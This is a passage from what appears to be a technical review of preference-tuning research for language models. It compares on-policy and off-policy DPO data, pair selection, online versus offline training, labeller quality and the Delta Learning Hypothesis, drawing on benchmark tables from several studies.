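EuroLLM improved in 10 of the 14 settings when trained on its own responses. It improved in eight when trained on aya-3B's responses, by 1.7 points at most. The average change was 0.55 points with its own responses and 0.14 with aya-3B's, though Zhang, Basirat and Elliott call the contrast sharp.

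Single tests account for much of that small difference. Most of the 3.6-point gain in Italian came from a multiple-choice knowledge test, on which the score rose from 52.6 to 62.0. When EuroLLM trained on all the languages, it scored only 52.4 on the same test. Without the result from training on Italian alone, the averages are 0.3 and 0.2. Nearly all of each 1.7-point gain from aya-3B's responses also came from a single test, which covered Danish word meanings.

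The researchers also trained aya-3B on its own responses. They report improvements in 11 of 14 settings, but their results table shows improvements in only seven, none larger than 0.6 points.

The researchers conclude that the source of the data, not its quality, drives the difference between own and outside responses. Their experiment can't show this, because aya-3B's responses had lower average rewards, so EuroLLM learned from worse text as well as from another model's text. The sampling temperatures also differed, at 0.7 for EuroLLM and 0.1 for aya-3B. At 0.1 a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, so the 64 responses to a prompt were probably very similar and the gap between chosen and rejected small. The two models' rewards had a similar spread, but it was measured across all the prompts in a language, so it doesn't show how much the responses to a single prompt varied.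 The researchers used the same rule to pick pairs from both models but didn't match their lengths. Training aya-3B on EuroLLM's responses would have been a useful check, because the outside responses would then have had the higher average reward.

The multilingual setting limits how far the result applies to recipes like Tülu 3. Machine translation of the prompts adds noise, and the Italian and Spanish results vary widely. The researchers trained small adapters instead of all the model's weights, and EuroEval does not test mathematics, code or precise instruction-following. In English, the closest match to other studies, the model's own responses were better by only 0.2 and 0.7 points. The languages are all European and written in Latin script, so the study provides no evidence about more distant ones.

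### How much depends on which responses form the pair

Differences of a point or less between sources are much smaller than the effect of choosing different pairs from a single source. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured that effect in *Finding the Sweet Spot* with four models, each trained only on its own responses. Each model wrote 200 responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model scored them.

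For each prompt, the researchers calculated the average reward μ and the standard deviation σ. They then picked seven responses: the best, the worst, and those closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ. Seven responses form 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each model, one for each type of pair, and trained 84 models in all.

Pairs with the chosen response at μ + 2σ and the rejected response at μ − 2σ gave the best results in most cases. Pairs with a small gap did badly. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 48.2 on AlpacaEval 2 with the best pair type but only 34.6 when the rejected response was at μ + σ. All the pair types improved on the starting models, and Llama 3 8B Instruct started at 23.8.

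In a further test with this model, Xiao and colleagues sampled 400 responses per prompt. The table shows the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores when the best response was always the chosen one. The gaps are approximate and are calculated on the assumption that rewards follow a bell curve, which puts the best of 400 responses about three standard deviations above the average.

| Rejected response | Approximate gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
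|---|---|---|
| μ + 2σ | 1σ | 28.4 |
| μ + σ | 2σ | 42.3 |
| μ | 3σ | 48.2 |
| μ − σ | 4σ | 48.3 |
| μ − 2σ | 5σ | 49.1 |
| Worst of 400 | 6σ | 42.0 |

The scores differ by more than 20 points across the rows, even though every row has the same source, prompts and chosen responses. A comparison of a model's own responses with other models' responses could therefore show a gain of several points only because the gap was 2σ in one condition and 3σ in the other.

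The last row shows that drawing more samples can lower the score. Developers commonly pair the best response with the worst. With that rule, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 45.2 with five samples per prompt, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400. The training loss fell as the number of samples rose, so the model got better at telling the two responses apart even though its answers got worse after 20 samples. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to outliers. The worst of 400 responses may be off-topic or obviously broken, and a model can learn to avoid such text without learning what makes one reasonable answer better than another.

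Their remedy is to take the chosen response from all the samples and the rejected one from only five. With this rule, scores rose fairly steadily up to 200 samples, with a slight drop after 100 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the response at μ − 2σ. In a normal distribution, the worst of five would average only about 1.2σ below the mean, but the table suggests that the exact position between μ and μ − 2σ hardly matters.

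These gains appear only on the judge-graded benchmarks. The same model's GSM8K score started at 75.1 and, under the improved rule, varied between 75.2 and 77.3 with no trend as the number of samples rose from five to 200. The researchers report these results as a check that the method does no harm. The study didn't equalise response length across the 21 pair types, although the length correction in AlpacaEval 2 removes some of the effect of length.

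### Length and labelling errors

A labeller that prefers long answers can bias the comparison towards the model's own responses. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), every method scored higher with on-policy data than with off-policy data. But the reward model that picked the on-policy pairs tended to rate longer responses higher, and models trained on those pairs became wordier. The chosen responses therefore differed in both length and source, and either could explain the higher scores. Methods without a reference model were also unstable on off-policy data and often made the model worse, so a study that relies on such a method may overstate the benefit of own responses in ordinary DPO.

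Labeling errors are a disadvantage of using a model's own responses, which are similar to each other and therefore harder to rank. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a preference model on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and others. On pairs of responses from the model they wanted to improve, it agreed with human annotators 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

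The preference model's errors depended on response length. On the policy's own summaries, it agreed with people in 72% of the pairs where they preferred the longer summary, but in only 34% where they preferred the shorter one. On other models' summaries, the figures were 78% and 59%. Labels from such a model would mostly teach the policy to write longer responses. Current reward models are more accurate, but they can still label the policy's own responses less accurately than other models' responses. If a study finds no benefit from on-policy data, less accurate labels may be the reason.

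### Separating the source from quality

Li and Khashabi came closest to directly testing whether the source of responses matters more than their quality. They kept between 10% and 50% of the UltraFeedback pairs and compared several ways of choosing them. One rule kept the pairs with the highest total reward, and another kept those the starting model was most likely to have written, judged by the total log-probability of both responses. Other rules selected for a wide gap in reward or for dissimilar responses. Choosing by total reward gave the best AlpacaEval score at every size except 50%.

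This suggests that when all the text comes from other models, its quality matters more than its similarity to the policy's own text, which agrees with the findings of Pan and colleagues. However, the rule for finding text like the policy's uses total log-probability, which drops with every additional token. The rule therefore also favours short responses, and may have performed worse for that reason.

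The large samples Xiao and colleagues used would allow a stricter comparison. An experimenter could draw 200 responses to each prompt from the policy and 200 from another model, and score them all with the same reward model. The experimenter would then pick one pair from each set, matching the two chosen responses closely in reward and length, and doing the same for the two rejected responses. Any difference in benchmark scores would then come from the source or from labelling errors. The test would have to exclude the other model's best responses wherever the policy had none as good, though a weak policy may have the most to learn from those responses.

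## Collecting new responses as training proceeds

The comparisons of sources so far used responses that a model had written before DPO began. A developer can also keep sampling from the policy as it learns. This takes more compute, but it worked better in most controlled experiments. The benefit depends heavily on the labeller, and slightly out-of-date responses seem to work about as well as new ones.

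### How pairs go stale

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two mismatches between a policy and its training pairs. The first exists from the start if another model wrote the responses. The second grows as training changes the policy, even if the SFT model wrote the responses.

Suppose an SFT model invents a detail in 50% of its summaries, misses the main point in 10%, and writes good summaries the other 40% of the time. A developer samples pairs from it and starts DPO, which soon cuts invented details to 5%. The other two kinds of summary grow in proportion, to 19% and 76%. Missing the main point is now the most common fault, but the stored pairs still target invented details more often. 40% of them compare a good summary with one that invents a detail, and only 8% compare a good summary with one that misses the main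 point. In pairs newly sampled from the current policy, those shares would be about 8% and 29%.

A reward model used to label new responses can also become outdated, because it learned from responses that existed when its training data was collected and may judge later ones less well. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that their preference model's accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the preference model's training data.

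### Rounds, online DPO and reinforcement learning

The simplest remedy is to run DPO in rounds. In each round, the latest checkpoint generates the pairs and serves as the reference model. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to describe the features inside a neural network, uses two rounds. Adding rounds does not necessarily add pairs, because developers often divide the prompts among the rounds. For example, 60,000 prompts split evenly over three rounds would give 20,000 prompts per round.

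Replacing the reference model lets the policy move further in total, because each round measures the policy's divergence from a new starting point. It also carries mistakes forward. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how noisy labels in one round can distort the policy, which then becomes the reference for the next round. Developers sometimes mix in older responses for stability. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) models this mix as the share of each round's data that comes from the current policy.

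Online DPO samples new pairs at every update. In Guo and colleagues' version, a language model labels the pairs. With 128 pairs per update, 2,000 updates use 256,000 pairs, and the policy trains on each pair once.

Reinforcement learning also samples from the current policy, but it uses a score for each response instead of pairs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has become more common than PPO, samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two of four answers are correct, the average is 0.5. Subtracting it gives each correct answer 0.5 and each wrong one -0.5, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

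Even this sampling is rarely exactly on-policy. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) points out that developers usually generate responses with separate, faster software instead of the full model in training, which introduces a small mismatch.

### Five explanations for the online advantage

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most careful early comparison of offline and online training. They trained an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model and used it to relabel public datasets for four tasks, including summarisation and helpful conversation. The offline runs trained a policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a second preference model, which then labelled new responses from the policy. Both used the IPO loss, and neither had extra gold labels. Most policies had 770 million parameters.

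They compared policies at equal divergence from the SFT model and measured each policy's win rate against a fixed strong policy, with the gold model as judge. Online training generally did better than offline training at the same divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four tasks. The gap was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. Tuning can't explain online training's advantage, because the researchers pooled offline results from many settings but used only one setting for the online runs.

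They then tested five explanations.

| Possible reason for the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data covers more kinds of response | Train offline on the online run's own pairs, in random order | Little improvement, except on data from Chat Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
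| Offline policies are worse at ranking responses | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Almost no correlation |
| The loss contrasts two responses | Train only on the better response in each pair | Gap remains, except on data from Chat Arena |
| The policy is too small | Use policies of up to 11 billion parameters | Gap narrows slowly |

The shuffling test matters most here because it holds the set of pairs fixed. In the summarisation experiment by Kim and colleagues, the on-policy run had five times as many distinct pairs as the run it was compared with, which could explain its advantage. In the test by Tang and colleagues, an online run of 4,000 updates in batches of 32 produced 128,000 pairs. The shuffled dataset contained the same pairs in a different order, yet most of the gap remained. A pair seems to be more useful for training the policy that generated it.

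However, performance held steady as shuffling increased, and fell only when the order became very mixed. The fourth test also complicates the result, because shuffled online data worked about as well as online training when the policy learned only from the better response in each pair. Coverage explains the gap rather well for that loss.

Developers who must use a fixed dataset may benefit from including responses from the SFT model. In a further experiment, pairs with one response from the SFT model and one from a policy 800 updates into online training worked better than pairs from policies at 800 and 4,000 updates. Both sets had a clear contrast, but only the first contained text that the model in training was likely to write. Lambert and colleagues also found that including the SFT model's responses helped in Tülu 3.

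All these results are win rates on simulated preferences, from models that were small even by 2024 standards. They are good evidence that the timing of the samples matters, but they can't be used to predict how many points a model would gain on GSM8K.

### How much depends on the labeller

Guo and colleagues found that human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO much more often than the reverse. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and the much larger PaLM 2-L labelled its responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the online model in 63.7% of comparisons and the offline one in 7.7%, with ties in the rest. They also preferred the online model on helpfulness, by 58.6% to 20.2%, and on harmlessness, by 60.3% to 3.8%. The online model wrote longer summaries, but raters gave it higher scores at any given length.

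These figures don't isolate the effect of new responses, because people labelled the offline pairs and PaLM 2-L labelled the online pairs. When the researchers replaced PaLM 2-L with smaller models, the advantage on summaries disappeared.

| Labeller for online DPO | Win rate against offline DPO, judged by Gemini Pro |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82.1% |

Online DPO lost to offline DPO when the labeller was the same size as the policy, although human raters scored the two about equally, at 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. In another run, online DPO with a fixed reward model as the labeller won less than 30% of comparisons with the version that used PaLM 2-L. Both versions learned from the current policy's responses, so the difference came from the labeller.

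In September 2026, Zhang, Zhou and Cai reached a similar conclusion with the data held fixed. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, they trained Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on conversations labelled by a gold reward model. Three rounds of DPO beat offline DPO at both sizes. The rounds used a separate preference model, trained from the same SFT checkpoint on the same pairs. It ranked pairs of generated responses more accurately than the policy trained with offline DPO.

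The researchers then tried to get this benefit without sampling new responses. Their method, DP3O, trains a preference model on the original pairs and uses its estimated probabilities as soft labels. A pair might get a label of 0.7 instead of a plain "chosen", which corresponds to a DPO margin of about 0.85. The hard label would correspond to an infinite margin, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified as the cause of overfitting. DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and cut training time by about 42%.

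Zhang, Zhou and Cai say that Tang and colleagues overlooked the quality of the reward model, meaning that better labels could explain the gains that others attribute to new samples. Better labels can't be the whole explanation, because the labels in Tang and colleagues' shuffled dataset already came from a separate preference model, and offline training on it still fell short. The two experiments are compatible if both the labels and the timing matter, but neither measured how much each contributed.

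Online training can also do worse than training on a fixed dataset when the labeller is unreliable. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weak model labelled the training data for Qwen2.5-3B, and the fixed dataset consistently beat new responses. The paper's explanation is that the policy's responses became less and less like those the weak model had been trained on.

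Zhang, Basirat and Elliott found something similar on Danish tasks with EuroLLM-9B. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases. That may be right, but the flat score could equally mean that the online run learned very little. The online run also sampled only 16 responses per prompt, against 64 in their main offline experiments, and a half-point difference is small for tests this noisy.

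### How fresh the responses have to be

The comparison closest to current practice comes from Meta. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied the latest weights to the model that generated the responses. That model kept its starting weights throughout the offline runs, received new weights after every update in the online runs, and received them at a set interval of between 5 and 100 updates in the semi-online runs.

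Every response came from the policy's family of checkpoints, so the offline runs started with no mismatch between the responses and the policy. Any difference in results comes from changes in the policy during training. The researchers used a program to label answers to mathematics problems and an 8-billion-parameter reward model to label responses to ordinary user requests. They trained separate models for the two tasks. GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard results below.

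| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

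Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and by 23 on AlpacaEval 2, which are large differences for preference-tuning research. But on mathematics, waiting 100 updates before copying the latest model to generate new responses did not measurably hurt results. In batches of 64, that is roughly 6,400 prompts between copies, so a developer can generate responses in large parallel batches. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that mild shuffling is harmless. On user requests, the same delay made training too unstable to use, partly because 32 updates already covered all 1,000 prompts.

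In the mathematics runs, the semi-online and online versions updated the reference model along with the generator, while the offline version kept its reference fixed. Some of the five-point gain may therefore come from updating the reference rather than from the sampling schedule. The runs on user requests all kept a fixed reference, so they compare sampling schedules more cleanly, though their scores come from judge models.

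The model that trained online on user requests fell from 47.4 to 35.0 on MATH-500, a loss that the judge-graded AlpacaEval results don't show. The model trained on both kinds of prompt avoided this loss, scoring 57.3 on MATH-500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct answer to each mathematics problem with every incorrect one, instead of using a single random pair. This made no substantial difference. Extra pairings of the same responses therefore added little, even though the responses were new and the labels came from a checker. They had similarly added little in Tülu 3's enlarged versions of UltraFeedback.

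Sampling from the policy can help only if some of the samples are correct. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares methods trained on GSM8K at several model sizes. With 0.5 billion parameters, an online reinforcement-learning method scored 32.5%, slightly below the best offline methods, and used 46 times as much compute. With 1.5 billion, it scored 58.0%, against 54.4% for SFT and about 49.8% for DPO. The paper attributes this to the larger model producing enough correct solutions to learn from. This is consistent with the coverage theory, although two model sizes are a weak test of it. On general reasoning benchmarks, all the trained 1.5-billion-parameter models scored close to the base model.

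### PPO against DPO on the same labels

Ivison and colleagues compared reinforcement learning (PPO) with ordinary offline DPO on a wider set of benchmarks. They took five preference datasets, cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs, and trained Tülu 2 13B on each with both methods. DPO used the pairs directly, while PPO used them to train its reward model.

PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean advantage of 0.7. Its advantage was largest on coding, at 2.9 points, followed by safety at 2.3 and reasoning at 1.3, but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. On UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, PPO raised the average from 61.0 to 62.2.

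The choice of dataset mattered far more. When the researchers trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, its average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

PPO also differs from offline DPO in several ways, including its loss and its separate reward model, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the 0.7 points comes from sampling. In a later run with Llama 3 8B, PPO beat DPO by 0.8 points with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and by 1.7 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Here too, a better labeller, in this case the larger reward model, helped about as much as switching from DPO to PPO.

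The gain is far smaller than the 23 points on AlpacaEval 2 in the Meta experiment, partly because Ivison and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks, many of which preference tuning hardly affects. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, PPO's advantage was 3.4 points. The Meta team also used a much newer model and a reward model that someone else had trained on other data, so its labels added information that Ivison and colleagues deliberately excluded.

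### Llama 3's rounds and OffSeeker's single dataset

Large developers began collecting preference data repeatedly during training early on. Meta's 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta collected new human preferences and SFT data, sampled from its latest models, and trained with SFT followed by DPO. For DPO, Meta mainly used the most recent preference batches so that the pairs would resemble the current policy's outputs.

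Llama 3's six rounds are good evidence of what a well-funded team chose to do, but they don't show that new pairs caused the model's results, because each round also changed the SFT data and the starting checkpoint. An ablation would have to compare one round with six, using the same total number of labels and keeping everything else the same.

*OffSeeker*, from January 2026, argues for collecting pairs once. Its developers trained Qwen3-8B to answer hard questions by searching the web. After SFT on 33,000 examples, they had the model attempt more tasks, scored the attempts with an LLM judge, and made about 21,000 preference pairs. They then ran DPO without further sampling, because sampling during training was expensive and slow. In a trial of GRPO, 50 updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes.

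The table compares OffSeeker with two agents that had online reinforcement learning. WebExplorer is the same size, and WebSailor-v2 has 30 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B | WebSailor-v2-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 | 74.1 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 | 44.1 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 | 35.3 |
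| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 30.6 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 | – |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 | – |

OffSeeker, which was trained offline, did about as well as WebExplorer, an online-trained agent of the same size, with each leading on three of the six benchmarks. OffSeeker also slightly beat an older 32-billion-parameter agent, WebSailor-32B, on both versions of BrowseComp. But the claim that it rivals 30B systems is true of only some of them, since WebSailor-v2 is ahead by 17 to 23 points on every benchmark they share.

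Most of OffSeeker's ability came from SFT, with DPO adding 1.0 to 3.9 points. WebSailor-v2 gained 6.7 to 15.8 points from reinforcement learning, though it started from a larger and stronger model. DeepDive-9B, another small agent, gained at most 3 points from reinforcement learning, and its score on BrowseComp-ZH fell slightly.

None of these comparisons trains the same SFT checkpoint to completion both offline and online, so they support offline training only as the cheaper option. They also aren't evidence against on-policy pairs, because OffSeeker's own SFT model generated both attempts in every pair. Its developers did not, however, sample new responses as training proceeded.

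### Sampling and DPO in 2026 recipes

Nathan Lambert, who led the work on Tülu 3, gave a talk in November 2026 titled *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. Lambert (2026) describes DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, as the start of a period in which large-scale reinforcement learning became the centrepiece of post-training recipes. R1's recipe alternates SFT with reinforcement learning and has no DPO stage.

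In the newest pattern described in the talk, a developer trains one SFT model, turns copies of it into teachers for particular subjects, and then uses on-policy distillation to combine the teachers' skills in a single student.

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. A teacher reads the response and calculates the probability it would have given each token.
3. Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rates as more likely than the student did, and lowers the others.

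If the student gives a word a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's is −1.39, and training makes the word less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8 instead, the log is +0.69, and training makes the word more likely. According to Lambert, MiMo-V2-Flash introduced the version with several teachers, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it.

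Developers still use DPO. Olmo 3 kept it in late 2025, followed by RLVR. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open family of models released in October, includes tests of offline, length-normalised and online DPO, and of ways to combine offline with online training. The specialist recipe may also use DPO to train the teachers, since Lambert says that developers train them with older kinds of recipe. But most of the effort now goes into other methods. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) lists six research questions that he considers badly underexplored. The list includes scaling laws for reinforcement learning but not the number of preference pairs.

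RLVR and distillation train on the policy's own text and produce strong models, but this does not prove that on-policy preference data works, because their feedback is very different from a preference label. In RLVR, a checker's verdict on a mathematics answer is nearly always right, whereas an LLM judge may reward length. In distillation, the teacher scores every token, so a 500-token response yields 500 scores, while a preference pair yields one choice between two whole responses. Either method could therefore beat DPO on a fixed dataset mainly because its feedback is better, rather than because it trains on the policy's own text.

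The Meta experiment used the same checker for its offline and online runs, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much of the improvement in mathematics depends on collecting new responses. Offline DPO, which used responses only from the starting model, gained 6.3 points on MATH-500, while online DPO gained 11.3. A little over half of the online gain therefore required no new responses during training. The rest came from refreshing the responses, possibly with some help from the updated reference model, and neither part came from enlarging the preference dataset.

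## Gains from pairs written entirely by other models

Even the offline runs in the Meta experiment used responses from the model being trained, but some developers use only responses from other models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), two small models wrote every preference pair, and a model trained on those pairs scored about as well as the official Tülu 3 model after DPO. Ai2 then used the same method for Olmo 3. These results are the strongest challenge to the view that preference pairs have to be on-policy.

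### The hypothesis and its small-scale tests

SFT normally helps only if the example responses are better than what the model already writes. Geng and colleagues argue that DPO can get around this limit because it learns from the difference in quality between two responses, which they call the delta. They hypothesize that in some pairs the chosen response is no better than the model's own, so SFT on it does nothing or does harm, yet preference tuning on the pair teaches the model to write better responses than the chosen one.

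Their first test used UltraFeedback. They removed every response from a model rated above 1100 on the chatbot-comparison site Arena, which excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and left Vicuna-33B, at 1091, as the highest-rated source. They then trained two higher-rated models on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised the averages to 59.0 and 64.5. The 8B model, rated 1176, is the clearer test of training on weaker models' responses, because the 3B model was rated only 12 points above Vicuna-33B. However, the 8B model's average rose by only 0.6 points.

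A second test replaced quality with something easy to count, the number of bold headings in a response.

| Training of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

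The model trained with DPO to prefer three headings to two turned nearly every word into a heading. It had learned to produce more headings, with no limit on the number. The hypothesis predicts this result, which also shows why training for too long on such pairs could be harmful.

In a third test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained with DPO to favor its own responses over those of a 3B model from the same family. Its average benchmark score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

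Only the UltraFeedback test relied entirely on other models' text. The 8B model wrote the chosen responses in the third test, and the 3B model wrote all the responses with headings, although from a modified prompt. These two tests are evidence that a model can learn from a quality gap, but they don't show that the source of the text is unimportant.

### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

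Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. The model labels each input, a list of d random numbers, as 0 or 1. Its d weights can be pictured as an arrow, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that arrow and the correct one, θ*. Accuracy is 80% at 36 degrees from θ*, 70% at 54 degrees, and 60% at 72 degrees.

Suppose the student is 80% accurate and its two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. For each input, the better teacher θ_c supplies the chosen label and the worse teacher θ_r the rejected one. Training raises the probability of the chosen label and lowers that of the rejected one. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. Averaged over all inputs, each update moves the student in the direction

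v = θ_c / |θ_c| − θ_r / |θ_r|

The better teacher points more nearly towards θ*, so v has a positive component along θ* even though both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of v consists of the teachers' errors. Training improves the student at first if

(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α_0²) − α_0 · s > 0

where α_c, α_r and α_0 are the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with θ*. The quantity s measures how far the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so s is usually close to zero. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student.

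However, the improvement can be very small. If all the errors are perpendicular, the student's accuracy in this example peaks at about 80.2%. Training for twice as long as it takes to reach that peak would bring accuracy back to roughly 80%, because the teachers' errors also build up. The theorem therefore explains how weak pairs can help at all and why the stopping point matters, but not why a language model might gain several points.

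Real pairs of models might do better than random teachers. Two models from one family probably share many errors, and shared errors cancel out of the difference between the models. Consistent differences remain, including those in style.

### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

For the main test, Geng and colleagues started from the 8B Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint and the 264,806 prompts left in the Tülu 3 preference mix after they removed duplicates. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct wrote all the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct all the rejected ones. Instead of using a judge, they assumed that the larger model's response was better. This avoided about $10,000 in GPT-4o fees and cut the computation needed to generate responses to about 6% of the original. They repeated the procedure with two other pairs of small models.

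| | Average of 11 | MATH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Writers of the chosen responses* | | | | | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.5 | 39.6 | 75.7 | 18.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | 41.6 | 66.2 | 7.2 | 44.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 | 63.1 | 77.7 | 17.8 | 64.0 |
| *Model in training* | | | | | |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 | 71.3 |
| After DPO, Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 24.9 | 75.0 |
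| After DPO, Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 15.8 | 72.5 |
| After DPO, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 36.1 | 78.6 |
| After DPO, official Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 32.8 | 80.4 |

The best of the three datasets beat the official one by 0.4 points on average, which is best read as a tie. The whole difference comes from AlpacaEval 2, and both models average 66.1 over the other ten benchmarks. The researchers also tried several dataset sizes and reported the best of five random seeds, although Lambert and colleagues had likewise picked the best of several seeds for the official model. A tie is still remarkable because GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in the official data higher, at an average of 4.44 out of 5, against 3.98 for those of Qwen 2.5 3B.

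All three models that wrote chosen responses beat the SFT checkpoint on MATH, so some of the gain there may come from seeing better solutions. Qwen 2.5 3B, which is about as good as the checkpoint on average, scores twice as high on MATH. GSM8K is better evidence for the hypothesis, because Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B both scored lower on it than the checkpoint, and training on their responses still raised the checkpoint's score by 5.5 and 3.8 points, respectively.

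The result did not depend on the size rule's labels or on the Tülu 3 checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and training with GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. On the 7B OLMo 2 SFT checkpoint, training on the Qwen pairs gave an average of 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the official preference data.

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extended the test to mathematical reasoning. One dataset paired correct and incorrect solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. The other paired a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions with those of a 3-billion-parameter model, without checking whether either was correct. DPO on either dataset raised the starting model's reasoning scores to a similar level.

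### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues then formed every pair from seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. This gave 21 datasets on the same 100,000 prompts. They had GPT-4o rate 10,000 responses from each model, and compared the average rating gap between the two models in each dataset with the benchmark results after training on it.

Scores rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 marks out of 5, then levelled off. The official Tülu 3 dataset, whose gap was also above 0.55, followed the same trend. Xiao and colleagues found a similar plateau when a model wrote both responses itself, at least until the rejected response became an extreme outlier.

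The quality of the chosen response mattered less than it does in SFT. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model improved the checkpoint more than SFT on responses from the 72B model. Once the writer of the chosen responses was about as good as the checkpoint, a better writer added little. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Both could be right if quality matters up to the level of the model being trained and the gap matters more beyond it. The dataset with chosen responses from the 1.5B model fits this reading, since it helped less than expected from its gap.

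Training on two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or the 14B model, so both responses were very good and the gap was small. During training, the model became less likely to write either response. Geng and colleagues suggest that this drop does the most harm when both responses are much better than the model's own, because DPO then suppresses good behaviour.

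### Olmo 3's thinking model

Ettinger and colleagues adopted the method for Olmo 3 Think partly because too few open models wrote out their reasoning to supply a varied pool for a judge to rank. They used a much wider gap, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. The table shows test results for a development version of the 7B model, including results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

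| | Average of 10 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
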